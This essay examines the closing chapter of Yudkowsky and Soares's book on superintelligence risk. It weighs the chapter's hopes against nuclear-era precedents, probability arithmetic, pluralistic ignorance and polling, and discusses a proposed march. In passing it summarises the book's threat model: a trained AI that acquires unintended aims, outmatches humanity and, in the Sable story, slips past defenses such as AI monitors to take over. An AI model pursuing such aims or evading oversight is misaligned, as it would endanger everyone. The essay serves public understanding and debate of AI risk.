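# "Where There's Life, There's Hope": the closing chapter of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

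## The chapter and its place in the book

"Where There's Life, There's Hope" is the fourteenth and last numbered chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Little, Brown and Company published the book in September 2025, and it reached the *New York Times* bestseller lists within weeks. The book is about artificial superintelligence, a machine mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and planning. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a machine, built by anything like present methods, would kill every human being. In the last chapter, they argue that people can still prevent this, and they say who should do what.

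Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, in 2000. Soares, a former engineer at Microsoft and Google, is its president. According to MIRI's strategy update of January 2024, the institute first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because it assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. At the end of 2020 Soares wrote that the institute's latest research push had "largely failed". In 2023 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, with the goal of an international agreement to stop work on smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore wrote the book after trying for years to solve the technical problem, and they no longer expect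 anyone to solve it in time.

### The argument behind the chapter

To make a modern AI system, engineers arrange billions of numbers, called weights, and run a procedure that adjusts them for months until the system predicts a vast body of text well. Yudkowsky and Soares call a system made this way, rather than written line by line, "grown, not crafted". Its makers can look at every weight but can't tell from the numbers how the system will behave in a new situation, much as parents can't predict a child's character from its DNA.

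The authors also consider what such a system will aim at. They use "wanting" to describe behavior, so the chess program Stockfish wants to win because it defends its pieces and lays traps, whatever it does or doesn't feel. Training that rewards success tends to produce this kind of persistence, because persistence helps a system succeed. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* points out that companies also have a commercial reason to ask for more of it, since they hope to use "AI employees" that act independently. But training does not determine which aims the system ends up with. Natural selection favored ancestors who left many descendants, but humans love ice cream and use birth control. A trained system could likewise pick up drives that served its makers' purposes during training but not afterward. The authors think it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences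 would match ours.

A superintelligence with other aims would not need people, and it would have many uses for the matter and energy they depend on. Malice plays no part in this. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the resulting fight to a cavalry regiment of 1825 meeting a modern army, one of the images Kraus (2025) picks out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the national-security publication Lawfare. Engineers usually improve a design by watching it fail, but here the first real failure would leave no chance to try again, so an alignment method would have to work the first time on a kind of machine that nobody had been able to test safely.

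The book's thesis is that if any group builds superintelligence with techniques and understanding remotely like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." On this view, the machine would kill everyone no matter where it was built, so nobody may build it, and caution by a single company or country does not help.

### What Chapter 14 contains

The book has three parts. The six chapters of Part I, "Nonhuman Minds", set out most of the argument above. Part II tells a story in which an AI named Sable takes over the world. Part III, "Facing the Challenge", begins with three chapters on the difficulty of alignment, the immaturity of the field and the world's response to warnings (Chapters 10 to 12). Chapter 13, "Shut It Down", sets out the remedy, a worldwide, enforced stop to developing more powerful AI (the halt). The halt depends on verification, the inspections and monitoring that treaty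 members use to check each other's compliance. The main thing to monitor is the GPU, the type of chip on which companies train and run large models. Chapter 14 then covers "what can be done, and by whom". MIRI maintains an online supplement that answers common questions on each chapter, and its governance team helped with a draft treaty.

The chapter opens with reasons for hope. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity has made painful sacrifices when it had to, and their main examples are winning the Second World War and avoiding a nuclear war.

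The authors then make requests of readers according to their position in life. They first ask people in government to signal that their country would welcome a treaty, but they do not ask any country to stop alone and fall behind. They want elected politicians to raise the subject with colleagues and prepare for an agreement, and those who remain unpersuaded to at least make it possible to slow or stop AI development later. They ask journalists to investigate and report on the subject with the seriousness it deserves. Everyone else can write to representatives, vote, march and talk about the issue. They can also keep using AI tools, because the authors accept that people who refuse could be at a disadvantage to those who don't.

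The chapter then advises readers to "live life well" once they have done what they can, advice they might not expect from a book with this title.

The ending addresses an objection the authors say they have heard from many people, that humanity will never get its act together. They reply "Maybe so," but add that "a surprising number of elected officials" have told them that they see the danger and dare not say so for fear of the repercussions. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view and each wrongly thinks that few others do. It ends when the view becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone holds it, everyone knows that everyone holds it, and so on. If the officials really are in that position, public opinion could change much faster than private opinion, since nobody would need to be persuaded. The authors don't name the officials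 or say how many there are, so readers have only their word that the number is surprising. The chapter's last line is its title phrase, "Where there's life, there's hope".

Two prayers that reviewers like to quote come from the short "Closing Words" after the chapter, not from the chapter itself. In the first, the authors pray that they are wrong, that they are shamed for it and forgotten, and that humanity lives happily ever after. They then decline to rest their hope on "doing nothing" and offer what they call their true last prayer: "Rise to the occasion, humanity, and win."

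### What the authors mean by hope

The proverb in the chapter's title doesn't commit Yudkowsky and Soares to much. They write that votes, protests and speaking up would be enough if everyone did their part. They answer "Perhaps; perhaps not" to whether Earth can survive if only some people do, and they give no probability. Hope here means that success is possible and that identifiable people could bring it about. A reader can accept both claims and still think a halt very improbable.

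Yudkowsky and Soares may well think so themselves. According to RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025), Soares called it a good bet that a child born today is more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. An overall estimate like that already includes the chance of a treaty. Taken literally, it leaves half a percent for all other outcomes for Roose combined, including a successful halt.

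On April 1, 2022, three years before the book, Yudkowsky announced in a post framed as an April Fool's joke that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard", and that survival was "unattainable". But the post defines dignity in terms of humanity's log odds of survival, and Yudkowsky answers "Don't be ridiculous" to the question of whether it means accepting certain death. A profile carried by DT Next nonetheless describes the turn as a shift toward helping people accept their fate.

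The definition uses the base-2 logarithm of the odds of survival. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds adds one unit, or bit. Raising the chance of survival from one half to two thirds doubles the odds (from 1:1 to 2:1) and adds one bit. Raising it from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 also adds about one bit, although doom remains almost as likely as before. On this scale, doubling the odds counts as much in a nearly hopeless situation as in a balanced one, so a person who expects to fail still has a reason to try and a way to measure progress. Yudkowsky later insisted, in an exchange in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, that the post "at no point tried to give an absolute number". That is a little hard to reconcile with the post's remark that doubling our chances would take them from 0% to 0%, though Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed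 a colleague's comment at the time that the zeros were not literal.

So the 2022 post already made a case for acting, but it offered no political route to survival. Yudkowsky wrote that getting people to listen was not the main problem, because if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. That is a good argument against relying on restraint by a few companies, but a much weaker one against a halt that binds all of them. Between 2022 and 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI came to take the prospect of such a halt more seriously. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium in *TIME*, and soon afterward he told an interviewer that he had assumed the idea had no popular support until friends kept saying otherwise. MIRI reported the same surprise in its January 2024 update. It now had less hope for a technical solution in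 time and more for public communication, and it called the outlook "a little less bleak". MIRI also wrote that "Policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us", but judged every other plan it knew of even less likely to succeed.

The view became modestly more hopeful about politics and darker about alignment. The audience changed far more, from people who might do technical research to officials and general readers, and the tone changed with it. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, an early reply to the 2022 post, accepted its premises for the sake of argument but complained that the framing was "demotivating and depressing". In cards, outs are the draws that could still win the game, and Chapter 14 reads much like a list of them. The book doesn't hide its pessimism, since the authors say on nearly every page that everyone will die. Still, "very unlikely to save us"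 leaves a reader with a different impression than "Perhaps; perhaps not", and anyone deciding how much of a career to stake on the halt would want to have seen the first phrase.

### If the authors are wrong about the risk

The urgency of every request in the chapter depends on the book's thesis. The chapter gives someone who thinks superintelligence is probably safe no separate reason to support a treaty. Kraus finds the thesis unproven because three questions remain open, and this objection therefore matters for the requests too.

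On the difficulty of alignment, Kraus objects that evolution, unlike AI development, had no engineer who could pause it, run test cases and change course. He adds that AI systems might themselves speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI capable of solving the problem would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system capable enough to be useful and safe enough not to kill anyone. The disagreement depends largely on whether there is a sharp break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones that could kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares assume there is, and Kraus does not see why.

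Another question is whether a misaligned system would win. Intelligence is not the same as power, and people could strengthen each of the defenses that Sable gets past in the story, such as through tighter security around the model's weights, stricter biology laboratories, and cheap AI monitors that read everything a stronger system writes.

The remaining question, what happens before superintelligence arrives, bears most directly on Chapter 14. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus thinks this implausible and expects visible disruption, public alarm and some response from governments. His point would seem to suit the last chapter, which asks for an alarmed public, but in the online supplement Yudkowsky and Soares play it down on the ground that "Humanity isn't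 great at responding to shocks." That claim is in tension with the chapter, which draws its hope from humanity's record of responding to them.

If the risk of extinction were 5 percent instead of near certainty, the expected death toll among 8.3 billion people would still be 415 million. Kraus, who shares none of the book's confidence, writes that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high. In an endorsement on MIRI's *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, takes a similar position. He doubts that AI is heading toward human extinction but still favors "prudent steps to guard against worst-case outcomes".

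Prudent steps stop short of a halt, though. If building superintelligence means certain death, a halt beats any alternative. If the risk is 5 percent, one has to ask what the world loses by waiting, whether enforcement could start a war, how much of the risk a halt would remove, and whether testing and security would remove nearly as much with fewer drawbacks. The level of risk also affects governments' incentives to race. A government has no reason to build a machine it is convinced would kill its own builders, but a 95 percent chance of an enormous benefit would be a strong incentive to get there first.

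Yudkowsky and Soares write that if everyone held a sixteenth of their belief, there would be treaties within the month. It isn't obvious how to measure a sixteenth of a belief, but a sixteenth of near certainty is about 6 percent. In 2023 the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, yet their companies kept building it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) also notes this mismatch. The companies continued despite their leaders' public concern because none could count on the others to stop too.

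Of the chapter's requests, the one to unpersuaded politicians holds up best if a reader puts the risk lower than the book does. It asks for what MIRI called an "off switch" in 2024, the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if governments later decide that they must. A person with some doubt about their current estimate of the risk could want this, whatever that estimate is.

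## Do the Second World War and the nuclear record give grounds for hope?

Chapter 14 offers two precedents as evidence that governments might use such an off switch. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a halt would be less than 1 percent as costly as fighting and winning the Second World War was for the Allies. They also recall that when the United States tested the first fusion bomb in 1952, anyone who knew the history of war had good reason to expect a nuclear war, but it never came. They write that the people who expected one were right about the bombs but "wrong about humanity's ability to decide not to die."

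*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page of the book's online supplement, says that humanity has done "a pretty good job" of managing nuclear proliferation for over eighty years. It notes that North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used them on its enemies, and it cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement by force. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the sign-up page for a march the authors hope to hold, adds that humanity backed off from building super-large warheads and some of the most dangerous bioweapons.

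### What the war cost

According to Chapter 13, the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people and deployed 600,000 aircraft and 200,000 tanks, at a cost of about $341 billion in 1942 dollars, or $6 trillion today. One percent of that is $60 billion. Common estimates put American spending alone at about $341 billion, so the Allied total was higher, which strengthens the comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that anyone who calls a halt impossible is claiming to know that countries could never care even 1 percent as much as they cared about the war.

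That is a fair answer to someone who thinks the world can't afford inspectors, but the main loss from a halt would be the benefits people went without. Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* accepts that superintelligence may "destroy us all" but argues for building it anyway because of the diseases it could cure. It suggests, without giving a calculation, that deaths from stopping could pass a billion. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would live to enjoy a superintelligence's cures, so people would lose nothing by giving them up. But a halt would also forbid systems well short of superintelligence, and their lost benefits could easily exceed $60 billion.

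I find timing a bigger problem than price.

The Allies made this effort only after their enemies attacked. Britain and France let Germany take Austria and Czechoslovakia before they declared war over Poland in 1939, and the United States entered the war in December 1941, when Japan bombed Pearl Harbor. The book's account starts in 1939, so it leaves out the years in which a smaller effort might have prevented the war. A halt has to come before a superintelligence attacks, and the authors doubt that a superintelligence would give fair warning.

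The war also involved one alliance defeating another, whereas a halt needs rivals to agree. Washington and Moscow cooperated while Germany threatened both, and fell out soon afterward. As part of the Allied war effort, the Americans and British also raced to build the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build it first.

### Why no nuclear war came

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the peace held because, for the first time in history, everyone with the power to choose war expected to suffer personally from it. This is a version of the usual explanation, deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking cites estimates that an American-Soviet war around 1963 would have killed 300 to 500 million people in the first couple of days, not counting deaths from fires or effects on the climate.

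*Taking World War III Seriously* (Current Affairs, 2022) quotes the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's account of the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, which fits the guess only in part. Khrushchev asked what good the Soviet Union's national honor would have done him in the last hour of his life, with both countries in ruins. He withdrew his missiles from Cuba in return for an American assurance about the Cuban government's survival. His advisers would have died too, but that prospect evidently did not make all of them cautious. By his account, they worried more that China and Albania would accuse Moscow of weakness, and he called them "maniacs".

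Deterrence also doesn't easily explain why nuclear states refrained from using their weapons against enemies that had none, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo developed against using nuclear weapons, and leaders came to see it as something a civilized state does not do. A skeptic can reply that the bombs would have achieved little in those wars anyway.

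"Where There's Life, There's Hope" gives much of the credit for avoiding nuclear war to negotiators, who worked for decades on arms agreements, monitoring and a direct line between Washington and Moscow. But the direct line opened in 1963 and the main treaties came later, so neither can explain how the world got through the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962.

Luck may partly explain why there has been no nuclear war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American ship dropped depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, and its crew thought war had begun. In the book's telling, three officers had to agree to fire, and only Vasily Arkhipov refused. Much of the story rests on recollections that emerged decades later, and historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing. Still, Arkhipov was chief of staff to a group of four submarines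 and could have sailed on another.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely detected five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. Quillette's essay mentions this alarm and another from 1995, when Russian warning systems misidentified a Norwegian scientific rocket as a nuclear launch.

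Several of these explanations can be true at once, but some are more useful than others to anyone planning a halt. Governments can copy treaties and inspections, but not luck. They could try to build a taboo, although the nuclear one grew around a weapon that had already destroyed two cities. Deterrence carries over only if leaders fear superintelligence as they feared the hydrogen bomb.

### What eighty quiet years can prove

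A simple calculation shows how likely it is that luck alone would produce eighty years without nuclear war. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war is *p* every year and that the years are independent. The chance of *n* years without nuclear war is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For eighty years, the results are as follows.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of eighty years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
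| 0.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 3% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The absence of nuclear war so far is strong evidence against an annual risk of 10 percent, but much weaker evidence for a risk of 0.5 percent over one of 2 percent. Someone who began with equal confidence in those two lower rates should now give 0.5 percent a 77 percent chance of being right and 2 percent a 23 percent chance. That still leaves a good chance that humanity was moderately lucky rather than skillful. If the rate is 2 percent, the chance of a nuclear war in the next eighty years is 80 percent.

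The risk of nuclear war was surely not constant, and much of it may have fallen in a few bad weeks. If all the danger lay in five crises, each with a one-in-ten chance of war, the world would get through all five without war 59 percent of the time. Eighty years without nuclear war may therefore include only a handful of real tests. Close calls add evidence beyond the fact of survival, because they show which safeguards held and how many were left.

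Only survivors can look back, which may weaken a peaceful record as evidence of low risk. Suppose history runs many times and a nuclear war leaves half as many people to study it afterward. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, 20 percent of the histories stay peaceful, but 33 percent of the people looking back live in a peaceful one. At 0.5 percent, the figures are 67 and 80 percent. Counting people rather than histories, a peaceful past favors the lower risk by 2.4 to 1 instead of 3.4 to 1. Philosophers disagree about whether people should correct their beliefs in this way. For extinction, the correction removes all the evidence, since everyone who looks back will see an unbroken record, however great the danger was.

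The same formula applies to a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares write that eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough". A halt with a 1 percent chance of failing each year would have a 45 percent chance of lasting that long. For a 90 percent chance, the yearly risk of failure would have to be about 0.13 percent, or one in 760.

### The record on building the bomb

The nuclear peace, including North Korea's restraint, depends on states not using weapons they have already built. The book argues that building superintelligence would itself be fatal, so the closer comparison is with the effort to stop states from building the bomb, which has been less successful.

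The most ambitious attempt came in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production. It would have wide powers of inspection, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States, then the only nuclear power, would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. That December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

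Both governments knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and they still could not agree on who should give up an advantage first. A halt to AI development would be easier in one respect, because nobody has a superintelligence to surrender yet, but the country with the best AI would still have to give up its lead.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, had a more limited goal. The five states that had already tested a bomb kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament, while the other members agreed not to acquire any and to accept inspections. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do, and about 190 countries have joined the treaty. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000.

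Compared with what Kennedy feared, this is a great success. But India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea all built a bomb after the treaty took effect, and North Korea had been a member until it announced its withdrawal in 2003. The world survived these four failures, but the authors think it would not survive if a halt on AI development failed even once.

The strike on Iran shows that a government will use force to stop another country's nuclear program, but it is weaker evidence that force resolves the dispute. Iran responded by suspending cooperation with international inspectors, and in 2026 it and the United States were at war. By November, the conflict had become what *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) calls "a frozen war of rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz". The United States also chose a target that had no bomb. Nobody has bombed North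 Korea's nuclear sites since it acquired one, and other governments may conclude that having a bomb deters attack.

The dispute with Iran has also damaged the treaty. Its members meet every few years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to references to Iran's nuclear program that the United States apparently insisted on. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognized nuclear powers for resisting the serious disarmament talks they promised in the original bargain.

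Limits on the two largest arsenals have lapsed too. New START, the last such treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. In September 2025 he offered to keep to the limits for another year, though without verification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out. Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally answered, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Russia's foreign minister then said his country would respect the limits for as long as the United States did.

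Negotiations on a replacement had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin complained that they should have started "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, and announced no arms control talks. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on the same principle in 1985, and leaders still affirm it now that the treaty's limits have expired. No nuclear war has followed in the ten months since the expiry, which suggests that the limits alone did not keep the peace, although that is a short test.

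The race for larger warheads ended, but the competitors gave up little by stopping. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons in 1961, and nobody has tested a larger one. Because the radius of a bomb's blast grows roughly with the cube root of its yield, a 50-megaton bomb flattens about 14 times as much area as a 1-megaton bomb, while fifty 1-megaton bombs can flatten 50 times as much. Once missiles were accurate, giant warheads were a poor use of material. Bioweapons are a more worrying example, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned them and then secretly expanded its program.

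### How far the analogy reaches

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the strongest states keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to others. A halt would forbid superintelligence to everyone, including the American military. This requires more of the strongest states, but it is fairer, and it would avoid the persistent complaint that the nuclear powers broke their promises to disarm under the treaty.

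Leaders also knew what the bomb did, so Khrushchev didn't need to be argued into believing that a hydrogen bomb would burn a city. Leaders can't see superintelligence demonstrated this way, because according to the book the first one would kill everybody. Until then, they have to act on a theory that informed people dispute. The ozone layer, which AI Frontiers lists among the crises the book says humanity handled well, is a weak precedent for the same reason. Scientists could measure the damage, and manufacturers could develop substitutes for the gases that caused it.

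The materials differ as well. Bomb-makers need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce and have few civilian uses. GPUs have many civilian uses, and companies around the world already own them. According to the book, researchers also find more efficient methods almost every year, often cutting the computing power needed to match last year's best model to 10 percent or even 1 percent. A fixed number of chips therefore becomes more dangerous over time, unlike a fixed amount of uranium.

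States would have less motive to break a halt on superintelligence than to keep nuclear weapons. A nuclear arsenal is useful to its owner, as North Korea's is, and a state that gives one up loses some protection. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would be useless to its builder, so a leader who understood the danger would no more want to cheat than to die. They grant that a leader who thought the odds were favorable might gamble, and say that a coalition of countries convinced of the danger would then have to apply pressure and, if necessary, force.

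The reply depends on leaders believing the book's thesis about as confidently as the authors do, and on their successors believing it for decades while nothing visible happens to confirm it. It also works better for superintelligence itself than for the steps leading up to it, because each more capable system would bring its owner money and military advantages as long as it didn't kill everyone. A leader who fully accepted the book's argument could still be tempted to build a system one step more capable than a rival's and stop there, and the authors say that nobody knows which step is the last safe one.

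## Raising the alarm: what citizens and journalists are asked to do

Leaders are unlikely to maintain a halt for decades unless they believe the danger is real and expect their voters to keep believing it. Yudkowsky and Soares try to create that belief through their requests to journalists and ordinary citizens.

"Where There's Life, There's Hope" asks journalists to look past "the easy headlines about Tech CEOs drumming up hype". The hype theory is that executives warn of extinction to make their products sound powerful. A reporter can test this by finding out what employees with nothing to advertise tell each other in private, or what the companies' own safety tests found. Yudkowsky and Soares think there are many such stories and that hardly anyone has investigated them.

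MIRI suggests that citizens who write to their representatives ask for an international pause on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. *Take Action*, an older MIRI guide, advises readers to be candid, to favor a large coalition over a small passionate one, and to keep the issue from becoming partisan.

"Where There's Life, There's Hope" tells readers they can keep using AI tools, since one person stopping would barely slow the industry. Subscriptions do help fund the AI race, but a boycott big enough to hurt the industry would take as much coordination as a very large march.

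Yudkowsky and Soares also reject violence. In *Are you saying we should panic?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they respond to people who ask how they can be sincere if they haven't attacked AI researchers. They argue that violence would poison the debate and make international cooperation harder. The Unabomber, who killed three people with homemade bombs in a campaign against industrial society, did not reverse industrialization. Yudkowsky and Soares aren't pacifists, and the halt they propose ultimately relies on states being willing to use force. But a state acting under a treaty can announce in advance what it will destroy and how to avoid it, and it can keep enforcing the rule everywhere. A lone attacker who wrecks one laboratory leaves the others running, so on the book's premises the attack would save nobody.

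### Whether to lead with extinction

Some allies advise Yudkowsky and Soares to campaign on job loss, AI-assisted terrorism or the water that data centers use, because these sound less strange than human extinction. MIRI refuses, arguing that people notice when someone campaigns on something other than their real concern, and that officials often respond well to the real one. Soares recalls dinners where guests brought up terrorism and an elected official answered that he was more afraid of self-improving AIs that could wipe out humanity and might exist within three years. MIRI adds that there may not be time to lead people gradually from small worries to large ones.

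The argument about remedies is the hardest to answer. A law against deepfakes doesn't stop a company from training a more capable model, and governments are unlikely to reach a worldwide halt while trying to solve a different problem.

The claim about officials rests on Soares's own meetings, and politicians who accept a dinner invitation from people worried about AI are probably not typical. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no expertise in "effective politicking". They object to hiding what one thinks, though, and an organization can talk about both kinds of harm without hiding anything. Humans in Control, an American grassroots group founded in January 2026, discusses scams, surveillance and employment alongside the loss of control over AI, and openly names an international agreement as its long-term goal.

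### How alarm stays private

A small example shows how pluralistic ignorance could keep the chapter's worried officials silent.

Suppose 60 of a legislature's 100 members privately fear superintelligence. Each of the 60 would speak up if sure of 30 allies, but each guesses there are only 10. So they all keep quiet, and their silence seems to confirm the guess. If a pollster sends every member a sealed letter with the true figure, each of the 60 learns of 59 allies but can't tell whether the others have read theirs, so a cautious member may still wait. If the pollster instead reads the figure aloud in the chamber, everyone hears it and sees everyone else hear it. The figure is then common knowledge, and the 60 can speak, although nobody has changed their mind about AI.

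Corrections of this kind can change some people's behavior. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most young married men in a sample from Riyadh privately approved of women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers told some of them the true share, 32 percent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 percent of those who weren't told.

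The example also helps rank the chapter's requests. A letter shows only one office what one voter thinks. A ballot is secret and covers dozens of issues at once. News stories and big marches are public, so an official who sees them knows that colleagues have seen them too.

It is harder to show that officials are in this position. They told the authors that they feared "the repercussions", which could mean ridicule from colleagues who secretly agree. It could also mean losing donors, and an official worried about donors may already know how many colleagues share the fear of AI. Common knowledge would make ridicule less likely, but it wouldn't replace lost donations.

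There is better evidence of private alarm among the staff of AI companies. Madison Mills's Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to them, many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several fear that executives will put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

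This is the kind of reporting the chapter asks for, and it counts against the hype theory, since employees' anonymous accusations against their own bosses do little to promote the company. But "many" doesn't specify a percentage, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than those who don't. Doubting that a model is safe to release is also a weaker view than expecting it to kill everyone.

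Some employees had already spoken under their own names. Irreplaceable's campaign page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, quotes a September 2026 post in which Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10 percent. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote the same month that AI "might kill everyone and we need to slow down". *You should come to the AI protest*, an appeal on a forum for effective altruists, tries to reassure current and aspiring lab employees that attending won't count against them, which suggests that some still worry about being seen there.

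### A quarter and a sixteenth

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a sixteenth of their belief would bring treaties within the month. They also claim that if everyone woke up with a quarter of it, and knew that everyone else had too, people would walk into the street and shut down the data centers, with soldiers and police officers alongside them. If Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance of extinction at 95 percent, a quarter of that is about 24 percent and a sixteenth about 6 percent.

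AI researchers may be near the lower figure already. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. Hubinger's estimate is above 6 percent, and he and Gao were both working at the companies they were warning about. They may think they do more good on the inside, or that one resignation would change nothing. Either way, people can believe the risk is this high and still work for a company in the AI race.

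Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly answer that a few thousand researchers are not everyone. Common knowledge would help a crowd, because people are more willing to act when they can see that they aren't alone. It helps companies and governments less. The laboratory heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction knew of one another's fears, but to stop they would also have needed commitments from one another and a way to check that these were kept.

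A month is also very fast. The quickest famous precedent is probably the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators in Moscow finished it in about ten days, but only after years of earlier talks. They left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections, which a halt to AI development would depend on.

The claim is more plausible if a fraction of a belief means a fraction of the odds. A 95 percent chance is odds of 19 to 1. A quarter of those odds gives a probability of 83 percent, and a sixteenth gives 54 percent. If everyone openly thought extinction more likely than not, countries might well sign a treaty quickly. But people would then be much more frightened than the phrase "a sixteenth" suggests, and their estimates would be far above the researchers' median.

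### What voters tell pollsters

The chapter asks politicians to consider whether the public is against them. It cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 69 percent of US voters said AI should be regulated as a dangerous and powerful technology. In a 2025 poll of UK voters, 60 percent supported laws against creating artificial superintelligence, and 63 percent supported prohibiting AIs that can make smarter AIs.

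Later American polls show similar majorities. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 US adults in the fall of 2025. It found that 64 percent wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it is proven safe and controllable, while only 5 percent favored fast development without regulation. In a March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until a condition is met. Unions, religious groups and AI safety organizations endorsed the declaration, which suggests that the cause can appeal across party lines. But campaigners have an interest in how pollsters word such questions, and the 69 percent results in 2023 and 2026 don't show a trend because the questions were different.

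The 2023 figure is weak evidence of support for a halt, since people can want a technology regulated as dangerous and still want it developed, as with aircraft. The later questions come closer to measuring support for a halt, but an optimist who expects a proof of safety next year could also support a ban until then. To measure support for what the book proposes, a pollster would have to mention international inspection of advanced chips, delayed or lost medical advances, and a readiness to bomb a data center in a country that refuses to cooperate. Support would probably fall, but these polls don't show how far.

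The polls also don't measure how much people care. Humans in Control hopes to make AI safeguards "a meaningful issue in the 2028 election", which implies they aren't one yet. Sixty-four percent of the about 270 million adults in the United States is more than 170 million people. If one in 1,700 of those people went to Washington on the same day, they would form a march of 100,000.

### A march that waits for 100,000 people

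Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a march of 100,000 people. On the march page of the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, visitors can pledge to march in Washington for a treaty against superintelligence, on the condition that 100,000 people make the same pledge. If that many do, the organizers will set a date, normally with at least a month's notice. If not, they will put their efforts into other strategies.

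The condition is there because many people would join a huge march on the National Mall but not a tiny one, and none of them can know in advance which it will be. *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* explains that a crowd this large would show anyone who speaks out that "you are not being a lonely dissident".

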